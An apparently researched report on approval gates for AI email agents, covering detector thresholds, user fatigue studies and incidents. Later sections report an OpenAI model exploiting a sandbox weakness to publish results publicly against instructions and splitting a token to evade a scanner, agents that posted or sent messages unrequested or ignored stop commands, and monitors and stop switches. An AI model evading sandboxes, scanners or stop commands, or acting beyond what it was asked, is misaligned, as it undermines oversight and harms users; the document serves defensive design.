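| Promise | "We will deliver on Friday." | "Yes, no problem." | "The office will close on Friday." |
| Price | "We can offer $40 a unit." | "Same terms as last year." | "You paid $40 in May." |
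| Admission | "The damage was our fault." | "We have since replaced the faulty valve." | "It was my fault we missed lunch." |
| Apology | "We apologise for the injury." | "That should never have happened to you." | "Sorry for the slow reply." |

A list of words such as "will", "fault" and "sorry" would flag most of the harmless sentences and miss most of those in the middle column. "Yes, no problem" is a promise only if the client has just asked for delivery on Friday, so the detector also has to read the client's email, including any text an attacker has planted there.

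The privacy tests above count only disclosures, so they don't show how often software misses promises or admissions. Cai and colleagues instructed the rewriting model not to add commitments, but their experiment did not measure whether it added any. The instruction also doesn't cover promises already in the agent's draft.

Ordinary code can extract every amount and date from a message and flag for the user's approval any that does not match the price list or the order record. This would catch a wrong delivery date stated in the reply, but not a "Yes, no problem" that agrees to one. Apologies and admissions usually have no record to check against, so a cautious organisation might require the user's approval for every reply to a complaint.

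### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 messages, 20 of them sensitive, and a detector finds 90% of the sensitive messages but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It catches 18 sensitive messages and misses two, but it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless messages. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are correct.

If s is the share of messages that are sensitive, d the share of those that the detector finds, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags, then:

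**share of flags that are right = s × d ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × f)**

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on s, the proportion of messages that are sensitive. If two messages in 1,000 were sensitive, about 3% of the same detector's flags would be correct. In a payroll department where 200 in 1,000 were sensitive, 82% would be correct.

Many detectors give each message a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the sensitive messages but also flags more harmless ones. This table illustrates the pattern with invented rates for 1,000 messages, 20 of which are sensitive.

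| Threshold | Sensitive found | Harmless flagged | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Low | 95% | 15% | 19 | 1 | 147 | 11% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches one more sensitive message and adds 99 approval requests, which cost $49.50 at $0.50 each. If the user recognises 60% of the problems she sees, the change is worthwhile when a leak costs more than about $83. A leaked salary file would easily cost more than that. But if the extra requests made her less careful and she recognised fewer than 57% of them, the low threshold would stop fewer leaks than the middle one.

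A language model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" gives the designer no threshold to adjust. The designer can have it output a rating instead, or run it five times and choose how many "unsafe" results are enough to hold the message.

### Choosing a threshold for each tier

An organisation can choose its thresholds from its own mail.

1. **Collect messages.** Draw a random sample of past messages from each recipient tier, with their attachments and the emails they answered. If 2% are sensitive, 1,000 messages will contain only about 20. Finding 18 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%, so common tiers need several thousand messages.
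2. **Label them.** Have two people who know the work judge separately whether each message should have waited for approval, given who received it. They should mark disclosures and commitments separately, and a third person should settle disagreements.
3. **Score them.** Run the detector on every message without showing it the labels.
4. **Set limits.** For each tier, decide how many misses per 1,000 messages the organisation can accept and how many approval requests users can handle.
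5. **Choose.** Take the highest threshold that keeps misses within the limit. If it produces too many requests, the detector is not good enough for that tier. The organisation then needs a better detector, or a narrower class of messages that the agent may send without asking.
6. **Check.** Test the chosen threshold on labelled messages that played no part in choosing it.

The limits might work out as follows, with the rates from the threshold table and invented numbers of sensitive messages.

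| Tier | Sensitive per 1,000 | Misses allowed per 1,000 | Threshold | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 5 | 2 | High | 13 |
| Known contacts | 20 | 1 | Low | 166 |

Colleagues get the high threshold because fewer of the messages sent to them are sensitive and the organisation accepts more misses. For simplicity, the example assumes that the detector works equally well in both tiers, but the organisation should measure whether it does. New outsiders, large groups and the public need no threshold if the gate already requires approval for every message to them.

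The organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, even if the change has nothing to do with privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that extra training that looks harmless can break a model's ability to judge what it may share with whom.

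## Do people decide better when they are asked less often?

Software will misjudge some recipients and content, so most gates leave doubtful messages to the user. Supporters of tiers assume that users will review these more carefully if they are no longer asked about routine ones. The largest set of usage data on this comes from Claude Code, where people approve commands and file changes rather than messages.

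### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and said that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. In August 2026 it gave a newer figure of 97%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show careless review, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One user rejects 70 requests, including all 10 dangerous ones. Another rejects 70 harmless requests and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both users approve 93% of requests, and only someone who knows which requests were dangerous can tell which user caught them.

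Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything they see. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and some may reject a plan just because they want a detail changed. A draft email is like a plan in this respect, so people might turn down more drafts than commands, though neither of Anthropic's figures measures this.

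Anthropic also paid for a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 testers work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so the right answer was to refuse. Only 143 testers (13.6%) did. Auto mode, in which a model makes the decision, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

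The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the claim that frequent requests wear people out, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest workers. But even at the start of a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were not protecting their own files, and Anthropic sells the product that did better.

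Tiers involve a trade-off, because the gate sends some wrong messages without asking. Let m be the share of wrong messages that it sends this way, r₀ the share that a user catches when the gate asks about everything, and r₁ the share that she catches, among those she sees, when it asks less often. Tiers stop more wrong messages only if:

**(1 − m) × r₁ > r₀**

If asking less often raised a tired user's catch rate from 5% to 17%, tiers would stop more wrong messages than asking about every message, even if the gate let 70% of the wrong ones through without asking. A user who already catches 60% would have to reach 75% to make up for a gate that lets 20% through. Whether tiers help therefore depends on how badly people review when asked about every message and how much they improve when asked less often.

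### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had completed around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude stops or the user interrupts.)

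Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works. The difference may also arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people who had always wanted fewer prompts and eventually changed the setting.

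This way of working suits programming better than email. A programmer can stop the agent halfway through a change and restore the old version of a file, but a user who interrupts after the agent has sent an email is too late. Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls by agents its customers had built, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Some of those customers already seem to let agents send routine messages. Sending meeting reminders was among the groups of actions with the highest autonomy scores, averaging 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Claude assigned both scores, and Anthropic could not see whether a person reviewed the reminders later.

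People often choose very broad settings. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed every program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The email equivalent would be a user who got tired of approving replies to one client and let the agent send any email to anyone.

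### An experiment with three designs

In August 2026 Yan compared three ways of asking for permission. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were part of the task, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

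- **Approve everything.** Participants allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- **Model review.** The model in Yan's test described earlier let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules.** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

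| | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Public travel post approved when asked | 7 of 34 (20.6%) | 13 of 44 (29.5%) | 15 of 31 (48.4%) |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

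People who used their own rules saw far fewer requests than people who were asked to approve every action, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required actions in all three groups.

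The rules gave little protection because most of them only required the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 on sending or publishing. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Participants had personally approved 133 of them during the day, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

One of the seven actions was a public post saying that the user was going travelling, much like the public post in the ten messages (9). Among people who set their own rules, nearly half of those who saw this request approved it, compared with about a fifth of the people who were asked about every action. Four people with their own rules never saw the request, because they had chosen "allow" or "never" for sending. Even if all four had refused the post, the approval rate would still have been 15 of 35, or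 43%.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an organisation can't judge an approval gate by asking its users whether they feel in control.

### Did fewer requests make people more careful?

The model-review group provides the clearest test. These participants saw 10 requests instead of 18, and 70% of them were overreach instead of 39%. If sparing people routine requests made them more careful, this group should have refused more overreach. They refused slightly less, though the difference could be due to chance.

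The number of requests doesn't explain the result for people with their own rules either. They saw slightly more requests than the model-review group, 10.9 compared with 10.0, but approved much more of the overreach. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risks, or they may have assumed that anything the assistant asked about was within the limits they had set. Yan's data don't establish which explanation is right. The comparison is also uneven, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action didn't see requests for it.

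Eighteen requests in about 11 minutes may be too few to cause the fatigue that tiers are meant to prevent. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more prompts, and a person who uses an email agent every day could get more than 50 in a week. The experiment therefore shows that fewer requests did not help people who were still fresh, but it provides little evidence about people who have been approving messages for months.

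Overreach isn't always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The task didn't include it, but 88% of the people who were asked to approve every action allowed it, as did all 31 people with their own rules who saw the request. Many of them probably thought the call was useful. Similarly, someone who buys the $12 travel insurance may want it.

Some approvals contradicted what people had said earlier. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about similar actions, such as whether the assistant should post a public update they hadn't asked for. Among people with their own rules, 56 later requests were for something the same person had said the assistant should never do, and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or clicked without thinking.

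### The limits of Yan's study

The simulated day had no real consequences. No employer or potential burglar would see the travel post, so people may have approved it more readily than they would in real life, or paid less attention to every request.

The software first assigned people to the three designs at random, but Yan later recruited more people only for the group that wrote their own rules, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the 94 people from the first round, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved everything, so the extra recruitment did not create the gap. But only 16 of the 94 wrote rules. Yan is the study's only author, and nobody has repeated it yet.

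The study's most important limitation for a send gate is that it put all sending and publishing in one category. That category covered an RSVP to a dinner host, a message to a roommate, a meeting invitation to a colleague, the call to the airport and the public post. A participant who wanted the assistant to send the first three without asking but never post in public had no way to choose that, which made "ask" a sensible choice.

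A gate that sorts by recipient could have separated these five actions. It would have let through the messages to the roommate and the colleague, as well as the RSVP if the host was a known contact, and held the call and the post for approval. The model in the second design made the same division without any rule about recipients. Yan suggests narrower rules of this kind but did not test them.

Coarse categories are only part of the explanation. Both actions that accessed private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Yet only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, while 23 chose "ask". They did not know which requests would follow, and many people may prefer not to commit in advance.

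People with their own rules in the study answered 381 requests in a total of about 57 minutes, or nine seconds each. At the $30 an hour used earlier, each request costs about $0.07, so asking about an ordinary reply to a colleague still costs about three times the $0.024 it saves. Writing the four rules took about 31 seconds, which used up most of the time saved on the first day. If the rules stayed the same, the user would save the full amount of time on later days.

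### Can software predict what people would answer?

If most people choose "ask" and then answer predictably, software could learn to answer for them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 203 people, though it studied access to data rather than sending messages. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share particular details with tools such as a travel-booking service or a tax program.

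In each case, participants could choose "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" or "never share". As in Yan's experiment, many avoided a permanent answer. When the tool was work email, they chose "share but ask next time" in 53.6% of cases and "always share" in 27.7%. The results for text messages were similar.

A model that combined each person's earlier choices with those of similar people predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any history from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four earlier answers raised it by 10.8%. Its accuracy was 94.4% on the predictions it was most confident about.

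A gate can predict people's choices accurately and still decide badly. The participants often allowed too much, and a gate trained on their choices would learn to do the same. In a quarter of the permission questions, Wu and colleagues included data that the tool didn't need. Participants shared this data in about 78% of cases when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and in about 38% even when they recognised that it wasn't.

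People's permission choices are also harder to predict in some areas than in others. For entertainment and smart-home devices, about 85% of people allowed everything or refused everything. For shopping, finance and travel, 32% to 44% did, and the rest decided item by item. Business email probably resembles the second group, since a user may be happy for an agent to send a client a delivery date but not a price.

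Predicting a stranger's choices is much harder. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine language models descriptions of 1,000 participants from five earlier studies, including Wu's, and asked the models to predict each person's answers to questions about sharing data with AI systems and chatbots. The descriptions covered demographics, experience with technology and stated attitudes to privacy, but not the person's earlier answers to similar questions.

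The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of the answers. Most of the questions had four or five possible answers, so random guessing would match 20% to 25% of those. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference. The result isn't directly comparable with the 85.1% in the other study, which used people's earlier decisions and a different set of questions. But together the two studies suggest that a gate should learn from a user's earlier decisions rather than from her profile.

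People's stated views on privacy were often not the best guide to what they did. People with a lot of experience of AI and chatbots were the hardest to predict, and they are also the most likely to use an email agent today. A company that sets its tiers by asking new users whether they are "concerned about privacy" may therefore give many of them the wrong settings. Flemings and Annavaram studied only data sharing, so nobody knows whether choices about messages vary as much.

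### Why people approve or refuse

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, examines the reasons behind such decisions through interviews with 18 software practitioners and then a survey of 115. Participants judged a request by its scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was working. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with destructive actions or anything involving sensitive data.

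These answers support tiers, since people already say they treat small and large risks differently. But they also said they reviewed less closely when they were short of time or trusted the agent. So a user may only glance at an important contract (6) that arrives five minutes before a meeting. The study, which is about coding agents, relies on what people said, so it can't show how carefully they actually reviewed.

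One of its recommendations is that when a user rejects a request, the software should find out whether she is rejecting one action or the whole approach. If she rejects the reply to the client (5) because the date is wrong, she probably wants the agent to correct it and ask again. If she doesn't want to answer the client at all, another draft wastes her time. A gate with a single "Deny" button can't distinguish these cases, and one that learns from her refusals could wrongly infer that she never wants to write to that client.

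### What the defenders of each design can claim

In Yan's experiment, the people who were asked to approve every action blocked the most overreach, but 40% of it still went through after only 18 requests. Anthropic's testers missed far more. These results support asking about everything only where requests are few and the user has time to read them.

Supporters of sorting by recipient or content have the least direct evidence, because none of these studies tested their tiers. Their best argument is that Yan's category for sending was too broad and that more precise tiers would have settled more decisions in advance. However, the model-review group suggests that asking more selectively may not stop people from approving overreach. The model referred all seven overreach actions to participants and only three of the 11 required ones, yet participants still approved 46% of the overreach.

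The results for standing rules depend on the type of rule. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without relying on anyone's attention, but also blocked 11 actions that the task required. "Ask" rules left the decision to a person who usually approved. Supporters can therefore defend firm rules, such as a ban on sending attachments to strangers, but they can't assume that people will write them when "ask" is an option. An employer could write the firm rules instead.

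The strongest figures are for a model judge, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. In Yan's experiment, model review cut the number of approval requests from 18 to 10 with no reliable loss of protection. But the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, whereas a wrong delivery date in a message doesn't look wrong. Anthropic says that someone who carefully approves every action would arguably lose protection by switching to auto mode.

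### The missing field experiment

None of these studies followed people as they approved real messages. A better test would run for several months in ordinary offices, so that any fatigue has time to develop. It would randomly assign employees to different gates, such as one that requires approval for every message, one with recipient and content tiers, and one with a model judge.

Real mistakes would be too rare for researchers to compare the gates. If 0.2% of messages are wrong, 1,000 messages contain about two errors. The researchers would have to plant errors, with the employees' consent but without saying when. The agent might prepare a message to the wrong Ben, attach the salary file instead of the team list, or promise a date that conflicts with the production schedule. The software would intercept every planted message before delivery, even if the user approved it.

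Researchers should plant the mistakes before the gate decides, not only among the messages the user sees. They could then count how many the gate would have sent without asking and how many the user approved, which would give m, r₀ and r₁ for the inequality above. They should plant few enough that people don't start to expect them, perhaps one in 100 messages.

A study should show some employees the same doubtful messages mixed with different numbers of routine ones, such as five or 50 a day, to separate the effect of fewer requests from the effect of the tiers themselves. If people catch more mistakes when they see only five routine requests, tiers help them pay attention to the messages that matter. If they catch the same share either way, tiers save time but don't improve decisions.

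To detect a rise in the catch rate from 15% to 25% with 80% power, the researchers would need about 250 planted mistakes per group that reach a person. They would need more if each employee receives several, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. They should also record how long messages waited, how often users edited drafts, and how many correct messages people refused. Without that last count, a gate could appear safe because its users refused almost everything.

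## Do messages sent without approval stay harmless?

A tiered gate lets some messages go out without approval, so its safety depends on those messages being harmless. Published cases show how each tier can fail, but not how often, because nobody reports the messages that caused no trouble.

### Messages to the user

Even messages to the agent's own user, such as a summary (1), can do harm, though they seem the safest. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes researchers' May 2026 report that messages Cowork sent to its own user without approval could leak her files. Cowork decided whether to ask for approval based on the recipient. A check on the content, or on whether the request came from the user, could have held the messages for approval.

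The June 2026 version of Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork is a general product description, not a reply to that report. Microsoft calls approval Cowork's primary safety mechanism and lists sending emails among the actions that need it. The list does not distinguish emails to the user from emails to other people, so it is unclear whether the exception the researchers described still exists.

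### Messages to colleagues

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to internal documents seen by the news site The Information. The Verge reported that the answer was meant only for the engineer, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*.

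An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and this gave staff access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. The exposure lasted about two hours, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data.

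The reports don't describe Meta's gate, but in effect it relied on the recipients being colleagues. A rule based on who could read the post would probably have let it through, because the answer apparently disclosed nothing confidential. A gate that was stricter about forum posts than about replies to the user would have held it. A check on whether anyone had asked for the post would also have held it, because the engineer had asked for an analysis, not a post. Even then, the engineer might have approved the post without noticing the mistake.

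The earlier cost comparison used a cost of $20 for a wrong reply to a colleague, which is far too low if the colleague can change who has access to a live system. With the same error rate and catch rate, asking the user first becomes worthwhile once a wrong reply would cost more than about $417. If the user would catch only 10% of technical mistakes, that threshold rises to $2,500.

### When an internal disclosure is a data breach

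The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's version both define a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A breach can occur even if nobody outside the organisation sees the data.

Sending the salary spreadsheet (3) to a colleague in another team is therefore a personal data breach unless he has authority to see it, for example because he is taking over payroll. A secret product plan that reaches the wrong team may do more damage, but it is a personal data breach only if it contains information about identifiable people. The same test applies to the staff update (4) that two contractors can read.

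The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, discusses a similar case in its guidance on breaches, where an organisation accidentally sends personal data to the wrong department. If the organisation can trust the recipients to delete or return the data, the risk may be low enough that it does not have to notify the regulator. It must still record the breach.

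Unauthorised access by Meta staff would fit the definition if the exposed data included personal data that these laws protect. The spokesperson's statement doesn't settle this, because the definition covers access as well as misuse.

### Messages to known contacts

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had the AI agent OpenClaw send him a news digest every morning at 5.30. In early 2026 he also gave it access to iMessage. By his account, it then sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts. *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star, does not give a cause. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Bloomberg that the software was unfinished and that most security breaches came from users who had not read its guidelines.

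Permission in Boyd's set-up apparently depended on the channel, since the agent could message people once it had access to iMessage. A rule based on the recipient would have stopped few of the messages, because Boyd, his wife and many of the other contacts would have counted as known. A check of each message's origin would have held them if, as seems likely, Boyd had not asked for them. None of the four properties covers repetition, and each message might have looked harmless by itself.

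### Can an automated reply bind a company?

A single wrong reply can also cost the sender money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused his claim.

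In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the company was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

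The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. It found negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care;
- the statement was untrue or misleading;
- the company had been negligent in making it;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it; and
- this caused a loss.

The difference matters for the reply that promises a delivery date (5). Suppose the client pays a crew $600 to unload the goods on Friday, but the goods arrive on Tuesday. Damages for misrepresentation put him where he would have been without the statement, so he could claim the $600. If the date were a contract term, he could claim what he lost because the goods were late, which might include the profit he would have made on Friday. A client who did nothing differently because of the reply would have no claim for misrepresentation.

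Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the decision as a small extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" and finds its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada failed to submit the contract terms it relied on, so a company that produced its terms might do better. The decision shows that a company may have to pay for an automated reply, but not that such a reply can commit it to a contract.

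Air Canada gave its chatbot permission by channel, letting it answer anyone who asked on the website. A content check that compared the refund terms in the reply with the airline's own page could have stopped the reply from being sent.

Nylas advises developers to keep a person involved whenever a message commits the company to money, contracts or legal positions. It says order confirmations and routine status replies can be sent without review, though both can contain a delivery date.

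### Public channels

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that published its work even though OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then submitted its method.

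OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The sandbox restricted messages by channel, which was the right property to check, but the model found a way around the restriction. Checking where the request came from could have held back the submission, because the request to use GitHub came from the contest's instructions, not from OpenAI. That check would have worked only if it also covered the route the model found. Withholding any login that can post publicly would add protection outside the sandbox.

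In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, wrote its program to rejoin them when it ran, and told the user it was doing this to avoid the scanner. An agent could disguise confidential text in an email in the same way, which is another reason for the gate to ask the user after a block.

### Safeguards for messages that nobody approves

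An organisation can limit the damage from messages it does not review individually, but most of the usual measures are based on advice rather than tests.

| Measure | What it does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text without remote content | Leaves out images and other items that a mail program would load from elsewhere | Moore recommends plain text for automatic replies |
| Delay before delivery | Gives a person or an alarm time to cancel | A plausible precaution, but not one of Nylas's five guardrails |
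| Volume limit | Ends a flood of messages | Nylas recommends it but gives no test results |
| Sampling after delivery | Shows how often the tier is wrong | Standard statistics, but no test with email agents |
| Log | Lets someone trace a mistake | Nylas recommends it but gives no test results |
| Stop switch | Halts all sending | Nylas recommends a manual switch; OpenAI tested automatic pausing but gives no figures |

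Short replies lose little in **plain text**, but a weekly report would lose its charts. Plain text doesn't restrict what a message says, so it would not have helped Meta or Air Canada. Readers can also still follow a link in a plain-text message.

Delaying messages before they are sent helps only if someone looks at the queue. If the user checks one waiting message in five and recognises 60% of the errors she sees, the delay stops 12% of errors. A ten-minute delay on a message the agent writes at 5.30 in the morning will probably stop none, because the user will be asleep.

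Delays work better when combined with volume limits. An agent that writes a message every five seconds reaches a limit of 50 in just over four minutes. Without a delay, all 50 have gone out by then. If the software holds each message for ten minutes, it can cancel all 50 when the agent reaches the limit.

**Volume limits** should be much stricter than the email provider's. According to Nylas, personal Gmail accounts can send about 500 messages a day, roughly as many as Boyd reported. Nylas suggests five an hour on an agent's first day. Before that, developers should compare at least 100 messages the agent would have sent with what a person would have approved. Even if all 100 were right, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

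Software can also receive the same notice of an incoming email twice and answer it twice. Nylas prevents this with a key computed from the incoming message and the planned action. If the agent's program repeats the request with the same key, the server returns the first result and doesn't send another message. The key does not stop an agent from writing new messages in a loop.

**Sampling** finds common errors more reliably than rare ones. In the earlier example, the agent sent 900 messages a week to people the gate classified as colleagues, and 18 of them reached outsiders. Someone who reviews 5% of the messages, or 45, has about a 60% chance of seeing at least one of the 18. If only one message had reached an outsider, the chance would be 5%. The review comes too late to stop a message it finds, but it can show that the gate should start requiring approval for that tier.

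A log should record every decision, including refusals, in a file that the software can add to but not edit. Nylas's sample log records the time, the recipient, the checks and the result, but not the text of the message. With only this record, a company could prove that it sent a reply but not what the reply promised. In a dispute like Moffatt's, where the customer had a screenshot, the company would need the text too. But storing the text creates another collection of confidential messages to protect.

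**A stop switch** has to work even if the model ignores commands to stop. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reports that Summer Yue's agent ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone while it was deleting her inbox. Nylas puts the switch outside the agent's program and has the sending code check it before sending. Once someone uses the switch, the agent can still read mail but can't send any. Nylas says this can stop sending in under ten seconds, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

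After pausing access to its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session, not just the latest action. The monitor can pause the session without waiting for someone to notice a problem, and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

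OpenAI gives no detection or false alarm rates for the monitor, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The company reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, but it is still adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The replays covered long technical tasks, so they don't show how well such a monitor would catch an agent that sends one wrong email.
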